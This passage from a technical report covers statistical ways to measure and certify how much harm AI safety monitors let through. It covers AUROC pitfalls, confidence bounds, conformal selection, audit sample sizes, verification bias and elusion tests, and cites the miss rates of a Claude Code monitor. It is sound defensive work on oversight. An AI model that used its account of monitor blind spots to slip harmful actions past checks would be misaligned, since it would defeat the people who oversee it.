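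The two rows of results also don't show which monitor is better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, because the monitors have different approval rates. If B's operator blocked another 900 approved items at random, B's harm rate would stay at 0.51%, so A's lower rate is not just the result of blocking more. But a stricter threshold would block the items B finds most suspicious among those it now approves. If more than 30 of the next 900 were harmful, B would have a lower harm rate than A at A's approval rate. The operator needs both curves to find out.

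So far, every passed harm has counted the same. Suppose instead that each one gets a severity weight, measured in wrongful blocks. All 50 of the harmful items that B approves are minor, with a weight of 10. A approves 18 minor ones and two severe ones, each with a weight of 1,000. The total costs are then:

- Monitor A: 18 × 10 + 2 × 1,000 + 920 = 3,100
- Monitor B: 50 × 10 + 50 = 550

B now does much better than A when harms are weighted by severity, although its unweighted harm rate is still more than twice A's. The severity-weighted harm rate is the total severity of the passed harms divided by the number of approved items, which is 0.24 for A and 0.05 for B.

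A plain harm rate gives an insult the same weight as a deleted database. Weighting harms by severity is the right way to fix this, but it makes the rate harder to measure. Two items account for 92% of the severity that A lets through. If a test sample happened to contain only minor harms, A's weighted rate would be about 0.02, and A would look safer than B.

### How AUROC can pick the wrong monitor

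AUROC equals the average recall across every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%, including rates that no operator would accept.

Two more monitors score the same 10,000 items. Monitor C gives 60 of the 100 harmful items higher suspicion scores than any harmless item, but its scores don't distinguish the other 40 from harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Monitor D spreads all 100 harmful items evenly among the most suspicious 30% of harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

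| | Monitor C | Monitor D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Recall at a 1% false alarm rate | 60% | 3% |
| Harm rate among approved items at that threshold | 0.40% | 0.98% |
| Recall at a 30% false alarm rate | 72% | 100% |
| Harm rate among approved items at that threshold | 0.40% | 0% |

D has the higher AUROC, but at a 1% false alarm rate it is barely better than no monitor, which would leave a harm rate of 1%. D is the better choice only if the operator can accept blocking more than about 20% of harmless items.

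Real monitors show similar gaps. Gao tested monitors that combined a model's internal states with the visible record of what it was doing. One had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of the target cases at a 5% false alarm budget. Another, on a different task, had an AUROC of 0.935 but caught 72% at the same budget. Because the tasks differ, this does not show that AUROC misranked two monitors for the same task. In an exploratory analysis, Gao did find one case where AUROC fell while performance at a 10% false alarm budget improved.

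Accuracy at a default threshold can mislead in the same way. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that classified text as safe or unsafe, directly or after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but with the threshold set to keep false alarms at 1%, it lowered a fine-tuned classifier's average recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. If 1% of items were harmful, the harm rate among approved items would be about 0.61% without reasoning and 0.87% with it.

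Reasoning pushed classifier scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, so a strict threshold could not separate confident mistakes from confident correct answers. On HarmBench, one of the nine test sets, the reasoning classifier caught 89% of harmful responses at its default threshold, with a false alarm rate of 44%, but it caught none when the threshold was set for a 1% false alarm rate.

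Averaging the harm over the whole curve does not solve the problem either. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a paper on rare diseases, gives a formula for one such average. In a monitor's terms, take the share of all items that are both harmful and approved, and average it over every approval rate. With base rate *b*, the result is:

b × (1 − b) × (1 − AUROC) + b² ÷ 2

Two monitors on the same traffic have the same b, so this average always ranks them as AUROC does. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives a similar warning about the area under the risk curve. A policy that does best at 50% to 70% coverage can have a good area and still do worse than other policies at 80%, where the operator may run it.

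AUROC is steadier on small test sets because every labelled item contributes to it, whereas recall at a strict threshold can depend on a handful of harmless items with high scores. If one monitor's curve lies below another's at every approval rate, the two monitors will rank the same way by AUROC as by harm rate. But once an operator has a threshold in mind, they should choose between monitors using the results at that threshold.

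### Putting an upper limit on the true harm rate

A harm rate measured on a test set is only an estimate. Monitor A's 0.22% comes from 20 harmful items, and another sample of the same traffic might have had 15 or 25. To guarantee a rate, an operator needs an upper limit on the true figure that is unlikely to be wrong. The simplest method uses the binomial distribution:

1. Fix the monitor and its threshold.
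2. Run the monitor on a fresh random sample of traffic, called the calibration sample, and keep the *n* items it approves.
3. Have people label the approved items, and count the harmful ones, *E*.
4. Find the harm rate *u* at which a sample of *n* items would contain *E* or fewer harmful ones only 5% of the time.
5. Certify the monitor if *u* is no higher than the limit.

The fourth step means solving this equation for u, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n:

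Σ C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to E

The Clopper–Pearson bound, u, is an exact 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate. If the true rate were above u, a sample with so few harmful items would turn up less than 5% of the time. For Monitor A, with 20 harmful items among 9,000 approved, the bound is 0.32%. For Monitor B it is 0.64%. With a limit of 0.6%, the operator could not certify B, even though its measured rate of 0.51% is below the limit.

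The harm rate may be above zero even if an operator finds no harmful items in a sample. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the usual rule that after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. To certify the running example's harm rate of about 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 approved items with none harmful. A monitor whose true rate was 0.01% would have about a 5% chance of passing, since the operator should expect three harmful items in a sample that size.

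The calculation also assumes that the operator chose the threshold before seeing the labels. Someone who tries many thresholds on one sample and keeps the best is likely to pick one that did well partly by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv handle this by searching a limited number of thresholds and dividing the permitted chance that a bound is wrong among them. With about 5,000 calibration images, their search takes 13 steps, so each step gets a thirteenth of the 0.1% chance they allowed overall. For a target error rate of 1%, the search found a threshold with a bound of 0.99%, and the error rate on separate test images was 0.92%.

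In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) test thresholds one at a time, from strict to lenient, in an order fixed in advance. They stop at the first failure and use the most lenient threshold that passed. This procedure lets them avoid dividing the error among thresholds.

### Conformal selection

Conformal selection chooses which items in a batch to approve by comparing them with a labelled sample. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applied it to answers from language models and to computer-written radiology reports, with the aim of picking out the reports that doctors could use.

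Each new item gets a p-value, which is a fraction. The numerator is one plus the number of calibration items that are harmful but look at least as safe as the new item. The denominator is one plus the total number of calibration items. If there are 999 calibration items and four of them are harmful yet look at least as safe, the p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. A low p-value means that few harmful items look this safe.

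Next, the method sorts the p-values of all *m* new items from lowest to highest. If α is the limit on the harmful share of approved items, it then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α × k ÷ m, and approves the first k items. With 1,000 new items and a limit of 1%, the cut-off for k = 500 is 0.01 × 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005, so if at least 500 items have p-values of 0.005 or less, the method approves at least 500. This meets the limit because about 0.5% of the 1,000 new items, or five, should be harmful and look this safe, and five is 1% of 500.

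The calibration sample reflects the base rate, so nobody has to know it separately. But the cut-off depends on the whole batch, so the method suits a batch of radiology reports better than an agent waiting for permission to run its next command.

The guarantee also covers only the average across batches. An expected harmful share of 1% could mean no harm in nine batches out of ten and 10% in the tenth. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) object in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that someone with a single batch wants to know about that batch. They also point out that the guarantee fails if the user looks at the results and then relaxes the limit to get more approvals.

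Song and colleagues' alternative simulates how the p-values of bad items would be distributed and uses this to set an upper bound, at every threshold, on the share of bad items among those approved. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the true share is below the bound at all thresholds simultaneously, so an operator could look at all the bounds before choosing a threshold without losing the guarantee. They tested the method on tasks such as picking out promising drugs, so it is still unknown how tight the bounds would be for AI monitors.

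Gui and colleagues count an empty selection as having no bad items, so a method that approves nothing satisfies their limit. They try to approve as many good items as possible but do not guarantee a minimum.

### Guaranteeing the approval rate as well

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, June 2026) presents a method that covers the risk among accepted items, the acceptance rate, and the system's usefulness all at once. Yu and Liu argue that each is necessary. A system that accepts very little can have low risk and still be a poor choice because declining items has significant drawbacks, while a high acceptance rate doesn't show how much harm gets through.

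The method needs three separate sets of data. Developers use one to build the system and another to choose the candidate settings and the limits. They use the last one only once, to certify. For each candidate setting, the method makes three checks:

- **Risk.** Each approved item scores its loss minus the risk limit, and each blocked item scores zero. With a 0.5% limit, an approved harmful item scores 0.995 and an approved harmless one scores −0.005. The average is below zero exactly when the harm rate is below the limit, so the method requires an upper bound on the average to be zero or less.
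- **Approval rate.** A Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the approval rate must be at or above the chosen minimum.
- **Usefulness.** The method adds up the value of approved items, subtracts a cost for each blocked one, and calculates a lower bound on the average.

Among the settings that pass the first two checks, the procedure chooses the one with the highest bound on usefulness. If none passes, it returns "infeasible". With a 5% error probability, all the guarantees hold together at least 95% of the time. Tan also proposes requiring both a limit on risk and a minimum coverage. Tan notes that earlier work usually maximised or reported coverage without guaranteeing it.

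The loss can be any number within a fixed range, so the method could in principle certify a severity-weighted harm rate. But part of the safety margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss, so a scale that ran up to 1,000 would need far more data than a harmful-or-harmless label.

Even with simple labels, the method needs a lot of data when harm is rare. Yu and Liu tried 35 candidate settings in a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With that many settings and a 5% error probability, certifying Monitor A at a 0.5% limit with their formula would take about 22,000 items with the same proportions, rather than the original 10,000. The binomial bound on A's harm rate was 0.32% with the original 10,000 items, but it applies to only one threshold, fixed in advance, and does not guarantee the approval rate.

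Yu and Liu tested their method only on image tasks. On one, it certified an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than an older method could, but the older method did better on another. The calculations apply equally to monitors, but there is no evidence yet on how often the method would return "infeasible" for a real monitor.

### Guarantees about other error rates

Many methods with guarantees for monitors limit only the miss rate or the false alarm rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* limits one of these rates for a monitor that checks a conversation or answer as it unfolds and raises an alarm as soon as a safety score drops below a threshold. One version of the method keeps the chosen error rate within its limit on average over possible calibration samples. A stricter version keeps the rate within its limit for all but a small share of samples, so it usually catches less harm.

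The false alarm rate and the miss rate are easier to control than the harm rate because each moves in only one direction as the threshold gets stricter. The false alarm rate can only rise, and the miss rate can only fall. The harm rate among approved items can go either way, since a stricter threshold removes both harmful and harmless items from the approved pile. It rises if harmful items make up a smaller share of the removed items than of the pile before the removal.

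A limit on false alarms provides almost no information about how much harm a monitor catches, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. In the paper's tests, the monitors kept false alarms within the limit on both collections of harmful conversations. They caught nearly all the harm in one collection, but their recall stayed below 80% on the other.

A limit on the miss rate is more informative, but it still leaves out the approval rate. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares three filters for a robot that navigates by camera. Each filter's threshold was set using the scores of known unsafe actions, so that the chance of accepting a new unsafe action stayed below the same limit for all three. The filters still refused different shares of safe actions, and the one that refused the fewest let the robot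 reach the most goals. A badly trained filter can have the same guarantee, but it will usually refuse more safe actions.

Those extra refusals also raise the harm rate among approved actions. With a 5% miss rate on the running example's traffic, the harm rate would be about 0.006% if the filter refused 10% of safe actions and 0.05% if it refused 90%.

Miss-rate guarantees do have a practical advantage, because an operator can calibrate them on harmful examples alone, with as few as 19 for a 5% limit. The guarantee also holds if harm becomes more or less common, provided the harmful actions stay similar. False alarm limits need harmless examples, and Gao calculates that a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent ones. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 such examples were available, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

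### How many examples a certificate needs

Most work on these guarantees concerns whether a certificate is valid once an operator has it. In September 2026, Priye and colleagues calculated how often an operator could get one. They limited the error rate among accepted items to 10% and the chance that any certificate would be wrong to 5%. They then asked how many accepted examples each group would need for an 80% chance of being certified. A group might be one of an agent's tools or a category of harmful content.

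| True error rate | Number of groups | Accepted examples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 179 |
| 5% | 5 | 287 |
| 5% | 50 | 450 |
| 5% | 500 | 600 |
| 9% | 50 | 13,407 |

The number of examples each group needs grows slowly with the number of groups. With fifty groups, each certificate can have at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, instead of 5%, which takes 450 examples instead of 179. The total still rises to 22,500, because each group needs its own examples.

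The number of examples needed depends far more on how close the true error is to the limit. When the true error is 9% instead of 5%, the gap below the 10% limit shrinks from five percentage points to one, and each group needs about thirty times as many examples, or about 670,000 across all fifty groups. A monitor that only just meets its target may therefore be impossible to certify in practice.

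A 10% limit would also be very lax for a monitor meant to stop dangerous actions. If the limit were 0.1% and the true harm rate 0.05%, the same calculation for a single group would require about 19,000 approved items instead of 179. The true rate is half the limit in both cases, but the second requires more items because harmful ones are a hundred times rarer.

Priye and colleagues tested their approach on a language model making tool calls, where an error meant an incorrect call rather than a harmful one. They could certify the system for all its traffic with a target of 70% correct, but for almost none of it with a target of 90%. They also tested a content moderator, but that guarantee covered the comments the moderator blocked automatically, so it concerned wrongful blocks rather than harm in the comments let through.

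Merging groups can make certificates easier to get. In a test on requests to a virtual assistant, merging freely let the researchers certify between 17 and 25 percentage points more of the traffic than merging only related kinds of request. But an operator who merged fraud with bullying to get enough examples would no longer know whether the limit held for either one. Priye and colleagues say that groups with legal or fairness significance should stay separate.

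### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the calibration sample. The binomial bound and the joint certificate assume that every item is an independent draw from the same source. Conformal selection needs a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that the calibration items and new items are equally likely to appear in any order.

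A change in the base rate alone can invalidate a guarantee. If the share of harmful items reaching Monitor A rose from 1% to 3% and its error rates stayed the same, the harm rate among approved items would rise from 0.22% to about 0.68%, more than twice the 0.32% upper bound from the calibration sample.

Thresholds can also fail on data that seems similar to the data used to set them. Gao set thresholds to keep false alarms at or below 10%, but the rates on new test cases were 18.7% and 20.0%. People and models that learn which harmful items a monitor approves can cause a larger change by sending more of those items.

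Priye and colleagues measured how well an operator could recover from a change in the mix of requests. In a test that certified answers as at least 90% correct, they raised the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30%, and correctness fell to 75%. When they knew exactly how the mix had changed, reweighting the old calibration data brought correctness back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

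Reweighting did not help when the requests looked the same but the right answers had changed. For a 5% change of this kind, fresh labels restored correctness to 91% but cut coverage roughly in half. For a 10% change, the procedure could not certify any threshold. Checking for changes also gave little protection, because with 2,000 test requests the researchers detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

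## Measuring harm in approved items by sampling

All of these guarantees require a human-labeled sample of approved items, which ordinary operation doesn't produce. Reviewers look at the items a monitor flags to decide what happens to them, but approved items go through without review. Reviewers therefore find the monitor's false alarms but don't see most of the harmful items it approves.

### Why misses stay hidden

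Suppose reviewers check all 10,890 actions that the monitor in the running example stopped, and correctly identify 900 as harmful. They also learn about 10 of the 100 harmful actions it approved, because users complained. On this evidence, the monitor caught 900 of 910 harmful actions, a recall of 98.9%, but it actually caught 900 of 1,000, a recall of 90%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who has the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5.

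The scan caught 50 of the 55 cancers found by biopsy, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of others with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer, so recall is only 57%. The bias also makes the false alarm rate appear to be 42% when it is about 9%.

The correction is fragile because it depends on a few misses. Corrected recall would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers and 87% if they had found one. Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54%.

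The harm rate among approved items corresponds to the share of patients with normal scans who have cancer. Biopsies of 40 patients with normal scans found cancer in 5, or 12.5%, and this estimate needs no correction if doctors chose the 40 at random. User complaints are not a random sample of approved items. Neither are the 52 dangerous actions used to calculate the Claude Code monitor's 17% miss rate, because staff picked them by hand.

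More work on the flagged items cannot solve this. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that when a filter chooses which documents people will read, labels from the chosen documents alone cannot put any useful limit on how many relevant ones it left out. The same holds for a monitor, because the flagged items would look identical whether the approved ones contained no harm or a great deal.

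Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also worked out that to rule out *m* misses among *N* left-out items, an audit must label on the order of N ÷ m of them, even if it finds no misses and has labelled every chosen item too. To rule out 100 harmful actions among the running example's 989,110 approved ones, N ÷ m is about 9,900. A simple random sample needs about three times that for 95% confidence.

### How many approved items to review

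The factor of three comes from the 3 ÷ n rule. If the true harm rate is *h*, a random sample of *n* approved items contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ h. An average reviewer gets through about 300 legal documents a day, according to *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O’Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024). At that speed, one person would need 100 working days to complete the 30,000 clean reviews that show a harm rate below 1 in 10,000.

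The table applies this to the running example, assuming that reviewers have also found all 900 harmful actions among the flagged ones.

| Reviews, all clean | Upper bound on harm rate | Lowest recall consistent with the sample | Chance that this monitor's sample would be clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,399 | 0.125% | 42% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 75% | 36% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 97% | Under 0.01% |

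The first row uses a sample size that is common in legal work. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces it to a calculation for a 2% margin of error with 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, object that the margin is two percentage points of the whole collection, which is of little use for estimating a quantity that is 2% or less. In the running example, a sample of 2,399 with no harmful items would not show that the monitor was better than no monitor, because the upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.125%, which is higher than the base rate of 0.1%.

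The last column shows why an operator shouldn't plan on finding no harm in the sample. For an 80% chance of finding none in 30,000 reviews, the true harm rate among approved items would have to be about 1 in 134,000.

An operator can also estimate the rate from the number of harmful actions in the sample, but the estimate will be rough. Three harmful actions in 30,000 would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.002% to 0.029%. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 3.8 million reviews, nearly four times the number of actions the monitor approved.

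Comparing two monitors takes just as much reviewing if the operator samples each one's approvals separately. Reliably telling a harm rate of 0.01% from one of 0.02% takes about 235,000 reviews per monitor. If both monitors have judged the same traffic, the operator can find out which one lets through more harm with far fewer reviews, by checking only the items on which they disagree. A harmful item that both approve adds one to each monitor's count, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

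### Reviewing suspicious items more often

Most approved items are plainly harmless, so a random sample consists almost entirely of them. An operator can instead select suspicious-looking items for review at a higher rate and correct for this afterwards. An item that had a 1 in 2 chance of selection counts as two items in the estimate, and one that had a 1 in 200 chance counts as 200. The estimate is then right on average, as long as every approved item had some chance of selection.

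Suppose the operator can afford 10,000 reviews in the running example and has a second model score the approved actions for risk. Half the reviews go to the 10,000 most suspicious actions, each of which then counts as two. The other half go to the remaining 979,110, each of which counts as about 196. The gain depends on where the 100 harmful actions are:

| Harmful actions among the 10,000 most suspicious | Typical error, plain random sample | Typical error, weighted sample |
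|---|---|---|
| All 100 | ±99 | ±10 |
| 80 | ±99 | ±63 |
| None | ±99 | ±140 |

(The errors are standard errors in the estimated number of harmful actions.)

In the top row, weighting makes the estimate ten times as precise. In the middle row, the sample will contain about 40 harmful actions from the suspicious group, but about 90% of the time it will contain none from the rest, and the estimate will be about 80, which is too low. The other 10% of the time, a single harmful action from the rest will add 196 to the estimate. In the bottom row, the operator would have done better with a plain random sample.

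This weakness matters for monitors because a monitor gives low suspicion scores to the harmful items it approves. Its scores may therefore be a poor guide to where its misses are, and a different model's scores could be better. Risk scores also can't reduce the minimum that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved, because their guarantee has to hold wherever the misses are.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

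Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate the share of that day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The measure resembles a harm rate among approved items, since users can only view what the platform has let through, but each item counts in proportion to its views.

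The company draws its daily sample using this weight for each post:

weight = viewsᵛ × (risk scoreᵍ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The exponents *v* and *g* control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives every post some chance of selection, and posts without a score get a stand-in such as the day's median. After labelling, Pinterest divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection. With both exponents at 1, a violating post that scored 0.01 counts about 100 times as much in the estimate as one that scored 1.

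A language model that can read images then labels the sample. Its prompt contains about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) of policy instructions, and the model returns a label, a reason and a confidence level. Before the company uses a new measure, the model must do well on examples labelled by policy experts, and its results must be close enough to the majority verdict of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample.

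For three policy areas, which Dobi and colleagues call A, B and C, the results were:

| Policy area | Labels per day | Increase in violating posts in the sample | Smallest weekly change it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times | 5.0% |

The increase is relative to a sample weighted by views alone. The last column is relative to the area's average, so for area A the system could detect a rise from 100 violating views per million to 106. Dobi and colleagues treat these figures as a best case because they assume errors on different days are independent. Labels from the language model cost about 95% less than human labels and arrive within a day instead of days or weeks. The measurements correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would not have been a good substitute.

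In a simulation of 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violating, raising the exponent on the risk score used to weight the sample from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower. With an exponent of 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

The simulation favored the method because its risk scores separated violating posts from the others well, averaging 0.8 for violating posts and 0.2 for the rest. Dobi and colleagues also tested a badly outdated risk model, which widened the interval by 63% without biasing the estimate. Violating posts still scored higher on average in that test (0.5 compared with 0.29). They did not test the case where most violating posts get low risk scores. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't check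 how precise the system is for very rare harms.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers make no errors. If they wrongly called 0.1% of harmless items harmful, which would be an excellent error rate for most purposes, then in 30,000 reviews of the running example's approved actions they would report about 30 false cases alongside about three real ones. The measured harm rate would be about 0.11%, eleven times the true rate of 0.01%.

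Dobi and colleagues give the general relation, where *r* is the share of harmful items that reviewers recognise and *e* is the share of harmless items they wrongly call harmful:

measured rate = r × h + e × (1 − h)

When harm is rare, false positives distort the measured harm rate far more than misses do. Reviewers who overlook a tenth of the harmful items lower the measured rate by at most a tenth, but there is no such limit on how far false positives can raise it. Dividing by the base rate doesn't remove this error. If the same reviewers, with 90% recall, measured both the approved actions and the unfiltered traffic, they would put the residual ratio at 0.57 instead of 0.10, making a good monitor look mediocre.

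Pinterest's tests suggest that a false positive rate of 0.1% is hard to reach. On one set of expert-labelled examples, the majority vote of three language models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained human reviewer's, so the human's rate must have been at least 2.7%. At that rate, 30,000 reviews would produce about 800 false positives, though these examples may be harder than ordinary posts.

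If the operator knows the reviewers' error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening recovers the true rate:

h = (measured rate − e) ÷ (r − e)

With a measured rate of 0.109%, an e of 0.1% and an r of 90%, it gives 0.0101%, which is correct. But the operator has to estimate e, and a small error has a large effect when e is almost as big as the measured rate. Suppose the operator tested the reviewers on 10,000 items known to be harmless and they got 10 wrong. The 95% confidence interval for e would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The low end gives a harm rate of 0.068%, nearly seven times too high, and the high end gives a negative rate. To estimate the harm rate to within half its value, the operator would need about 1.9 million harmless test items, even ignoring chance variation in the main sample.

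The test items also have to resemble the traffic, or the estimated error rates will be wrong for the sample if reviewers make more mistakes on risky or popular posts. Pinterest therefore estimates error rates on items drawn in the same way as the sample. The company normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the formula when e reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, e would be more than nine-tenths of the measured rate, so the correction would be necessary but too imprecise to be much use.

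Rechecking only the positives takes less work. Only about 33 of the 30,000 reviewed actions would be labeled "harmful", and experts could recheck all of those in a day. Similarly, when Pinterest's measure jumps unexpectedly, the company sends policy experts the posts labeled as violating that most affect the estimate. The experts usually find that the false positives are borderline, so some disagreement about what counts as harmful will remain.

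Rechecking positives doesn't catch harm that the reviewers overlooked. Grossman and Cormack expect a competent lawyer to recognise at most about 70% of relevant documents. If reviewers of agent actions did no better, 30,000 clean reviews would put an upper bound on the harm rate of about 0.014% rather than 0.01%. The error could be much larger if the reviewer were a language model with the same blind spots as the monitor, because it would overlook the harmful actions that the monitor had approved, and the sample would look clean however large it was.

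### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have argued for years about elusion, a measure almost the same as the harm rate among approved items. In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the case. Software ranks the documents, and people read the most promising ones and discard the rest unread. To check what they have missed, lawyers often read a random sample of the discarded documents. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Relevant documents correspond to harmful items, and discarded documents to approved ones.

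Grossman and Cormack point out that if 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion of 1%, and that people commonly present such a figure as a sign of success. "By itself, elusion conveys no useful information," they write. In a similar example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up no more than 0.5% of the whole collection, so the guaranteed recall is only 50%.

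O'Halloran and colleagues compared the elusion test with a more thorough check in a real Irish case about the collapse of an insurance company. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for material that the other side had requested. For the thorough check, an independent reviewer read a shuffled sample that included documents the barristers had accepted, rejected and never seen, without knowing which were which. The independent reviewer also reread the elusion samples. Six requests had complete results for the commercial search tool:

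| Request | Recall by elusion test, original reviewers | Recall by elusion test, independent reviewer | Recall by blind sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

If the blind sample is correct, the original elusion tests overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points for five requests and underestimated it by 14 points for one. O'Halloran and colleagues' results give little support to one of their explanations, that reviewers miss relevant documents because they know they are reading discarded ones and expect to find nothing. Across all ten requests, the independent reviewer's recall estimate was higher than the original reviewers' for six and lower for three, so the original reviewers usually found more missed documents. Another of their explanations, that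 a few changed labels can greatly alter the result when relevant documents are rare, better fits request 9, where recall fell from 91% to 40% on the same sample.

Grossman and Cormack also helped write this study, and they own the trademark on the rival search method that did better in it. This is a reason to be cautious about the comparison of tools, but less so about the comparison of tests.

The elusion test also covers only part of what gets left out. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for legal technology specialists by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives a hypothetical example with 5,000,000 documents:

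| Pile | Documents | Relevant, estimated from a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Read and accepted | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

Elusion is 2%, because the test covers only the documents nobody read. Among all the documents left out, 8% are relevant. A lawyer who assumed the reviewers made no mistakes would calculate a recall of 76%, but recall is 37% when their mistakes are counted. ACEDS also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample gave a recall of 100% and a blind sample of the whole collection gave 64%. In April 2025, a US magistrate judge in a case about insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to rely on an elusion sample alone.

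The same mistake is possible with a chain of monitors. Claude Code's second stage releases some harmful actions that the first stage flagged, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. An audit that sampled only the first stage's approvals would therefore overlook more than half of the misses.

Operators can also mislead themselves by repeating the test until the monitor passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes lawyers who stop searching if a sample of discarded documents contains nothing relevant, and otherwise resume the search and test again later. Repeated testing makes them more likely to stop because of a sample that looks better than the discarded documents as a whole. The monitor in the running example would pass such a test with 2,399 reviews 78% of the time, and if allowed two attempts, it would pass 95% of the time without any improvement.

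The criticism of elusion applies only partly to AI monitors. A court wants to know what share of the relevant documents the lawyers found, which can't be calculated from elusion without the size of each pile and the number of relevant documents in the accepted one. Someone about to rely on an approved action wants to know how likely it is to be harmful. The harm rate among approved actions gives that probability, even if the monitor did nothing to reduce it.

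An operator can answer both questions by sampling the flagged items as well. Grossman and Cormack recommend this for legal work. Their sample has 400 accepted documents, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded, shuffled together for a reviewer who doesn't know which group each came from. They acknowledge that finding nothing relevant in the 1,600 gives only a coarse upper limit of 0.23%. (This is slightly higher than 3 ÷ n because they use a two-sided confidence interval.) With that limit, the running example's monitor could have any recall from 28% to 100%.

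## How online platforms measure the harmful content people still see

Throughout the year, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube run tests similar to the elusion tests lawyers run in individual cases. They sample what users viewed, have reviewers label the sample, and publish the share that broke the platform's rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls this share prevalence. YouTube calls it the Violative View Rate, or VVR.

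### Counting views instead of items

Both measures count views rather than posts or videos. Facebook explains that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. It compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe.

The measured harm rate can depend heavily on whether a platform counts posts or views. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 posts, ten of them harmful, and the posts collect 10 million views in total. The harm rate among the posts is 0.1%. If each harmful post gets ten views, prevalence, the share of all views that go to harmful posts, is 0.001%. If one of them instead gets 100,000 views, prevalence is about 1%.

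Prevalence also includes harm that the platform eventually catches. Platforms usually publish content first and review it later, according to Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator. Thousands of people may therefore see a post before anyone removes it. Facebook's measure covers views of four kinds of violating content:

- content that people saw before Facebook detected it or a user reported it
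- content that was waiting for review
- content that Facebook checked and wrongly left up
- content that nobody detected or reported

The harm rate among approved items would leave out posts that Facebook removed late, because the monitor eventually stopped them. This matters little for a monitor that judges an AI agent's actions before they run. But if a monitor reviews actions only afterwards, its operator should also count harmful actions caught late, as Facebook does, because the damage may already have happened.

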